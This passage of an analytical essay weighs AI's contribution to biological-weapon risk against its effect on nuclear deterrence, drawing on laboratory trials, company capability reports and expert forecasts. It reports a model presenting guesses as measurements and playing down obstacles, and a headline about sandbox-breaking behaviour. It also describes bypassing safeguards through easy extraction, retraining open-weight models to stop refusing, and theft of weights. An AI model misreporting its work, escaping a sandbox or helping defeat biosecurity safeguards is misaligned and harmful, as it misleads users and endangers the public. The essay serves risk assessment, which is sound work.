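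Zhang and colleagues then ran a larger study of their own with eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with AI or without. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI outperformed experts on three of the four sets that experts had also attempted.

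That comparison may make the novices look better than they were, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The written results also depend heavily on ten people, some of whom may have had practice at testing language models. But the gain is too large to be chance, and it could have been larger. Novices with AI got 28 per cent on the virology test, while o3, one of the models they could use, had scored about 44 per cent by itself, so they would often have done better to copy the model's answer.

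### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI's help with physical laboratory work, which the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Half of them could use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the filters for dangerous questions switched off. Both groups received training only in safety and how to use AI. They had to work out for themselves what to do and which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones.

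Three of the five tasks together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 47 specialists and 30 people with excellent forecasting records to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Share of participants who succeed | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as the researchers assumed when planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
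| All three core tasks, as specialists and forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| All three core tasks, actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells, the easiest core task, actual result | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Only nine people finished the core tasks, five without AI and four with it, so the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it could be from 0.24 to 2.62. Even a ratio of 2.62 would mean that AI raised the success rate only from 6.6 to about 17 per cent. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with such a low success rate had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore good evidence that AI did not have a huge effect in mid-2025, but only weak evidence that it had none.

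Other measures suggest some benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, but they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. People with AI also grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

Small gains could compound over a long project. If AI made success at each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely, success at all three would be 2.9 times as likely. The effect is smaller in practice because the same few talented people tend to succeed at everything, and the gain for the core tasks in the pooled analysis was only 1.32 times.

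More than half of the group without AI kept cells alive and growing, a skill that specialists had expected to require a mentor, and five completed all the core tasks with search engines and videos. If practical skill is a weaker barrier than specialists thought, the danger is greater even without AI, and AI can add less to it.

### Why the laboratory results were so much weaker

A test question supplies the relevant facts, usually in an expert's words, whereas a novice at a laboratory bench has to notice which facts matter, describe them and recognise a bad reply. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and 40 per cent of those with access never gave a model a photograph of their work. Participants with and without access both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI lost some confidence in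 it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the participants' conversations and notebooks with a colleague, and report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that some failures came from choosing the wrong materials. The more obvious explanation is a lack of hands-on practice, which is what Richard Danzig concluded about the Aum Shinrikyo cult. In one core task, participants had to choose materials on a computer before starting the practical work. The original analysis recorded that 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right ones but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that practical skill was the obstacle. However, many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials, and then used them. Only 29 had a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent)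 succeeded.

Much of the failure therefore began with bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the worst mistakes. If all 60 people who had requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41 per cent rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose well may also have been more skilled at the manual work, and it covers only one of the three tasks. But it suggests that repeating the trial with current models would show a larger effect, and nobody has yet published such a repeat.

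*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, another SecureBio article (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), goes further and warns against relying on laboratory inexperience for security at all. SecureBio exists to reduce biological risks, so it might be expected to stress them, but its argument fits the surprising success of the novices who had no AI.

Models still have trouble choosing the next experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real projects, each cut off just before the scientists made that choice. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria for a good choice. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they had failed to use. A novice, unlike an experienced biologist, could not give such hints.

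### Trained people and newer models

Someone with a few years of training may gain more from AI than a complete beginner, and would need less help to be dangerous. No published laboratory trial has measured this. METR observes that trials with experts are harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and their success is harder to define. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies released four leading models while it was under way.

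The best evidence on trained people comes from AI companies' own tests, most of them done on paper. In one Anthropic trial, biologists planned work on a virus. *Section 2*, an online extract from the company's report on its Mythos Preview model of April 2026, gives average scores of 0.27 for the comparison group and 0.68 for the group with the new model. The plans from the group with the model still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures.

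When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it reported an exercise in which five teams, each with a biologist, an expert in operations and a skilled AI user, tried to plan a catastrophic attack. The teams said the model helped them moderately or a lot at most stages, and least with acquiring materials and production. Every plan had at least one critical gap. All five teams chose the same general type of weapon, which suggests that the model was steering them towards familiar ideas. The exercise had no comparison group without AI, so it can't show how much worse the plans would have been without the model.

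A harmless exercise in the same report gives a stronger sign of uplift. Six pairs, each a biologist and an AI expert, had 16 hours to design ways of protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Judges estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with a specialist in plant diseases. Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September. The plant disease specialists did slightly better in that one, though judges could not reliably tell their work from the general biologists' work. With so few teams, the change in order means little. In both exercises, AI closed most of the gap between a trained biologist and a plant disease specialist.

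Anthropic measures its models against two levels of danger. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon, which is close to what Fearon fears. Anthropic says it cannot be sure whether its recent models reach this level and treats them as if they do. A model reaches the second if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to create a new weapon. In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach the second level, but said this was much less clear than before and that the model might already match world-class experts in a few areas.

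The September report explains the doubts about the second level. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, presented guesses as measurements, and played down real obstacles until users objected. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught its errors, while others built on them. No expert in the tests rated it as equal to a world leader in the field. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post on the blog thezvi that quotes Anthropic's November report, the next model was modestly better but still rated its ideas as more original than they were.

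Anthropic runs these assessments on products it wants to sell, although outside experts do much of the grading. Its verdict on the second level also rests partly on judgement, because no single score would settle it. The blog's author agrees with the November verdict but doubts the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in time.

### Between a laboratory result and an attack

Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials. An attacker would have to set up a laboratory and obtain the materials without attracting attention, then combine the separate steps, produce enough of the agent and spread it. A trial of one stage is therefore weak evidence about the chance of an attack.

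An attacker would also face fewer limits than the volunteers, who could not work on the tasks outside their sessions, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks. Aum, for example, kept trying for years. If a novice had a 5 per cent chance of finishing the core tasks in eight weeks, and each attempt were independent of the last, the chance of finishing within a year, or about six attempts, would be about 27 per cent. The true figure could be lower, because people who fail once are probably less able than average, or higher, because they also learn.

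None of the trials of novices covered biological design tools, which are models trained on genetic sequences or protein structures instead of ordinary text. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Brian Hie of Stanford University used one called Evo to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria. Hie says newer versions can produce proteins that might help treat cancer but could also be used to create new toxins. Using these tools has so far required expertise, so they mainly help people who already have some, but they would also help beginners if a chatbot could operate them on a beginner's behalf.

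### Safeguards on closed and open models

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training to make biological weapons. Anthropic's safeguards combine filters that check conversations as they happen, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and stronger security against theft of the model.

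The company now offers its best model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations doing medical research can apply to use Mythos, the same model with looser filters.

Biology is harder to filter than nuclear weapon design, because people developing vaccines ask many of the questions that an attacker would. In August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than its predecessor. Anthropic says protection is as strong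 as before, but outsiders cannot easily check how many dangerous requests get through.

Filters also vary between companies. In Zhang and colleagues' study, nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from 2025 models. SFist reports that biosecurity experts who test chatbots told The New York Times in April 2026 that several had given them detailed advice on weapons. David Relman of Stanford said one chatbot had answered questions he had not thought to ask, and that the company's later fixes were not enough. The companies replied that the information was already public and would not enable anyone to cause real harm. The trial results partly support the companies, since good written answers have not yet made many novices competent in the laboratory.

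These filters don't help if someone copies the model. Anthropic said in June that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model. It did not think any state was making this a priority. A state capable of stealing the model would probably already have experienced biologists, so the theft would speed up an existing programme more than create a new kind of attacker.

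An open-weight model is the easier route for a small group, because users can retrain it at low cost to stop it refusing. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to reverse, but a user can still give the model the missing papers to read. Before releasing open-weight models in 2025, OpenAI retrained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and found that it still did worse than o3. Other developers have published much less, and DeepSeek has disclosed nothing about any tests for biological risk.

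Open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones in general ability, so anyone can download a model stronger than those in the Active Site trial. The trial's modest results therefore do not show how much help an attacker could get from AI today. Because this lag is short, filters on closed models give governments only a few months to strengthen other defences.

### Defending against biological attacks

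One such defence is for companies that make synthetic DNA to compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. They can also ask who the customer is. Anthropic tests whether its models can design orders that would pass these checks and still work. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets, though the company doubts that the score predicts real success and plans to drop the test. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that screening software could miss designs altered by AI, then worked with the software's makers on an update that caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to function. The update protects only against orders to companies that use it.

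AGI might design vaccines quickly, as Fearon hopes, but design is a small part of the time needed to get a vaccine into use. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Testing and manufacturing took nearly all the time in between, so AI that produced the design in an hour would have saved two days. AI thus helps defenders less in the laboratory than at the computer, as the trials found for novices. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that found that professional researchers also use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

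Earlier detection could make more difference. If infections double every five days, a warning 30 days sooner comes when there are one sixty-fourth as many cases. Laboratories can look for unusual genetic material in sewage or hospital samples, and AI could help pick out a new threat among millions of harmless sequences. Masks and better ventilation don't depend on AI, and they also work against new airborne diseases.

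A policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) recommends nine layers of defence. It argues that governments may be able to stop a lone attacker by restricting information and materials, but mostly have to deter states. Weak layers can be effective together. If each of nine independent layers stopped 30 per cent of attempts, only 4 per cent would get past them all. But real layers overlap, so an attacker with skilled help from AI might get past several in the same way.

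Most of these defences depend on governments paying for them before an attack. SFist reports that the Trump administration has scaled back some oversight and biodefence funding, and that important federal posts remain empty.

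## Forecasts and surveys of experts

A government choosing between quieter submarines and better detection of new diseases has to weigh the danger of nuclear war against that of an epidemic. Researchers have studied the two in very different ways, and a calculation about satellites cannot be compared directly with a laboratory trial. Experts can, however, estimate the yearly chance of each event, which puts both dangers on one scale, though the estimates are only as reliable as the experts' judgement.

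### RAND's workshops in 2017

In May and June 2017 RAND held three workshops on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. They had 16, 19 and 15 participants, including nuclear specialists, AI researchers and officials. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports that participants generally agreed that AI could seriously undermine deterrence by 2040, but disagreed about how.

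The experts disagreed most sharply over whether AI could find an enemy's retaliatory forces. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that it could. Another group expected states to keep their launchers hidden by using neural networks that learn to produce convincing fakes. That group included a prominent expert on such networks.

Geist and Lohn mainly warn that a tracking system only has to seem capable to frighten a rival into building more weapons or firing early. One that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. In a RAND model, destroying one mobile launcher took three large warheads with a ten-minute flight time, but only one or two on cruise missiles fired from nearby. The chance to strike would last only minutes, so the attacker would feel pressure to take it. The defender would be alarmed to see such missiles moving closer.

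That warning still looks sound in 2026, and Karl Mueller has since made much the same argument about AGI. Geist and Lohn's expectations about AI now look cautious. They thought that by 2040 AI might play parts of military war games better than people, and mentioned the computer game StarCraft as a step towards this. A DeepMind program reached the top league of StarCraft II in 2019. Geist and Lohn also set superintelligence aside, reasoning that it would save or destroy humanity whatever happened to nuclear strategy. Proponents of the strongest versions of the balance view instead assume that one government would control a superintelligence.

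The workshops produced no probabilities, so nobody can score them or compare them with estimates of other dangers.

### Forecasts of nuclear catastrophe

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed 110 experts on nuclear policy, 41 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Respondents estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent among experts, 1 per cent among superforecasters and 10 per cent among the public. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent.

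These figures cover nuclear war from every cause, so they do not show how much of the danger comes from AI. Nobody seems to have published a survey on how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war or to let one state disarm another, though two questions in this study come close.

The median participant would not have changed their forecast if missile submarines became more detectable by 2030, and those who would have changed it disagreed on the direction. By contrast, the median expert's forecast would have doubled if a non-state group acquired nuclear weapons, and risen by about half if Iran did. Even when considering only nuclear danger, these experts worried more about new owners of nuclear weapons than about more detectable submarines, which fits Fearon's ranking.

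But making submarines easier to detect is still far from being able to destroy a whole fleet at once, and few people in 2024 would have expected any country to have that ability by 2030. A paper published by OpenAI describes a future that nobody asked the forecasters about, in which a century's worth of military science happens every decade and the newest American submarines are outdated before the last of them enters service.

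The other question was how much the risk of catastrophe would fall if the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain agreed on how to assess AI in nuclear command and control, and suspended its riskiest uses. The median expert thought this would cut the risk by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster by 7 per cent. In absolute terms, the median reductions were 0.5 and 0.04 percentage points. These figures come closest to an estimate of AI's contribution to the risk, but they leave out four nuclear states and every use of AI outside command networks.

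*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports the median estimates of a team of forecasters with excellent records. They gave a 20 per cent chance both that the United States would make a neural network an essential part of its nuclear command and control by 2028 and that the public would know of it by 2038. For China they gave 15 per cent. One forecaster thought China more likely than the United States to do it (70 per cent against 60) but much less likely to be found out (15 per cent against 35), which gives a combined chance of about 11 per cent for China and 21 per cent for the United States. The forecasts therefore depend as much on secrecy as on adoption, and they do not cover whether adoption would make war more likely.

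### Forecasts of epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* did try to isolate the effect of AI. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached certain levels of ability and that governments and companies had adopted certain safeguards.

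The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25 per cent, but safeguards reduced it to 0.4 per cent. These safeguards were demanding: the best models would have to be closed and protected against users who try to get round their filters, and major economies would have to make DNA companies screen customers and orders. The first condition does not hold today, because open-weight models are only months behind the best models.

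Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Later that year, Parry and colleagues surveyed another 77 specialists and superforecasters. Their median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, not the 1.5 per cent that the earlier experts' answers might suggest, even though it also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Perhaps few of them knew about the o3 result. It is also possible that when people imagine an AI with expert knowledge of virology, they assume it has other dangerous abilities too, and that a high test score alone worries them less.

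After learning that AI had not helped novices complete the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial, the respondents who answered again lowered their median estimate to 0.2 per cent. They said it would rise to 0.7 per cent if a repeat with newer models found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and only 5 per cent without it. However, they expected only 7 per cent of novices to succeed with AI in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030.

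*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers only attackers acting alone. It estimates that the yearly risk of such an attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent if AI enabled another 10 per cent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if a study of the other stages of an attack also found a significant effect. The report equates this increase to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of roughly 2 million deaths per epidemic. The experts and forecasters who reviewed it gave similar estimates, all highly uncertain.

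### The two dangers on one scale

The nuclear forecasts cover about 21 years and the epidemic forecasts cover one year. If the nuclear risk is the same every year, a 5 per cent chance over 21 years is about 0.24 per cent a year (1 − 0.95^(1/21)). Multiplying each yearly chance by the smallest death toll that counts as such an event gives a minimum for the expected deaths per year.

| Event and group | Chance per year | Minimum expected deaths per year |
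|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe, experts | 0.24% | 24,000 |
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.05% | 5,000 |
| Epidemic, experts, no assumption about AI | 0.3% | 300 |
| Epidemic, experts, AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| Epidemic, experts, AI helps half of non-experts make influenza | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 400 |

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is thus more likely than a nuclear war that kills 10 million, but nuclear war has the higher minimum expected toll. If epidemics killed 2 million people on average, the 1.5 per cent risk would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, more than the experts' minimum for nuclear war. But nuclear wars could also kill far more than 10 million, and nobody asked either panel for an average death toll.

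This comparison still sets all nuclear danger against an epidemic risk that AI has raised. A fairer one would count only the risk AI adds. For epidemics, the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent is 1.2 percentage points, or at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. For nuclear war, the only available figure is the experts' estimate that limiting AI in command networks would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Spread over 21 years, that is about 0.024 points a year, or at least 2,400 expected deaths annually. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.04 points would come to about 190. These figures are too rough to show which danger AI increases more. Even a large gap would have been hard to interpret, because the nuclear figures measure the effect of a policy and the epidemic figure measures the effect of a capability.

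Counting deaths also leaves out much of what the balance view predicts. If a state used AI to make its rival's arsenal useless and then dictated terms, it would end the nuclear balance without killing anyone.

In 2022 the institute ran a tournament that asked the same 169 experts and superforecasters about both dangers, among other threats, including the chance that each would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. For nuclear weapons, the median was 8 per cent among 12 nuclear experts and 4 per cent among superforecasters. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that experts and superforecasters both rated biological risk lower than nuclear or AI risk. The organisers had participants forecast the worst biological outcomes without written explanations, because they feared giving attackers ideas. The tournament ended before ChatGPT appeared, and its nuclear forecasts also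 do not separate out the effect of AI.

### Surveys from 2026

Respondents in more recent surveys mostly rank the misuse of AI above its effect on nuclear forces, though the questions were not designed to compare the two. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 American national security practitioners. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the practitioners ranked hostile misuse of AI, such as making biological or cyber weapons, as the most important threat to the country. This only partly supports the view that AI mainly spreads destructive capabilities to more actors, because the hostile user could be China or Russia rather than a small group. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, paid for the survey.

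In the foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that policy still keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions, but that AI is entering sensing, warning and decision support. This fits the 2022 forecasters' view that neural networks might enter command networks in limited ways by 2028.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost all the AI leaders its reporters have asked in private also name an engineered pathogen as their greatest fear. These leaders know their models well, but few know much about submarines or missile launchers. Axios also describes a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, in which 272 researchers gave a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm by 2030, and over 20 per cent without efforts to reduce the risk. Those figures look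 far higher than the others, but the study counted $100 billion of damage as a catastrophe, which is less than some single hurricanes have cost. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds that severe damage to democracy or privacy also counted. There is no fair way to convert the result into an estimate of deaths.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular survey of experts, which had 339 members when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, described it. In May and June 2026 its members estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two speeds of progress:

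| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The published figures do not separate nuclear war from disease or from AI acting on its own, but they show that these experts think the speed of progress matters a great deal. Speed also matters in the argument about whether threatened states can protect their arsenals in time.

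### Reasons to doubt the numbers

Both forecasts are so low that eight decades without a nuclear catastrophe favour the superforecasters over the experts only slightly. The chance of avoiding one since 1945 would have been 82 per cent at the experts' yearly risk of 0.24 per cent, and 96 per cent at the superforecasters' 0.05 per cent.

The panels were also small and partly self-selected. Williams and colleagues emailed 514 nuclear specialists, and 110 took part, few of them from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. A third of all participants gave at least one answer that contradicted another answer or their own explanation, and the researchers discarded those answers. The survey closed in August 2024, before New START expired and before two wars with Iran.

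Expertise in a field does not guarantee good forecasts of AI's effect on it. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median virologist expected 40 per cent of novices with AI to complete the core laboratory tasks, and the median superforecaster expected 16 per cent. The true figure was 5.2 per cent. The groups of virologists and superforecasters were too small for the difference between their forecasts to be conclusive.

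Forecasters have, by contrast, underestimated AI's progress on tests. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress that AI later made on four mathematics and language tests, and experts gave 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent. The same kinds of people overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory, so it is unclear whether their estimates of the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic should be raised or lowered. Nobody has run a comparable test for nuclear forces.

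Track records also do not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views of the risks by 2100.
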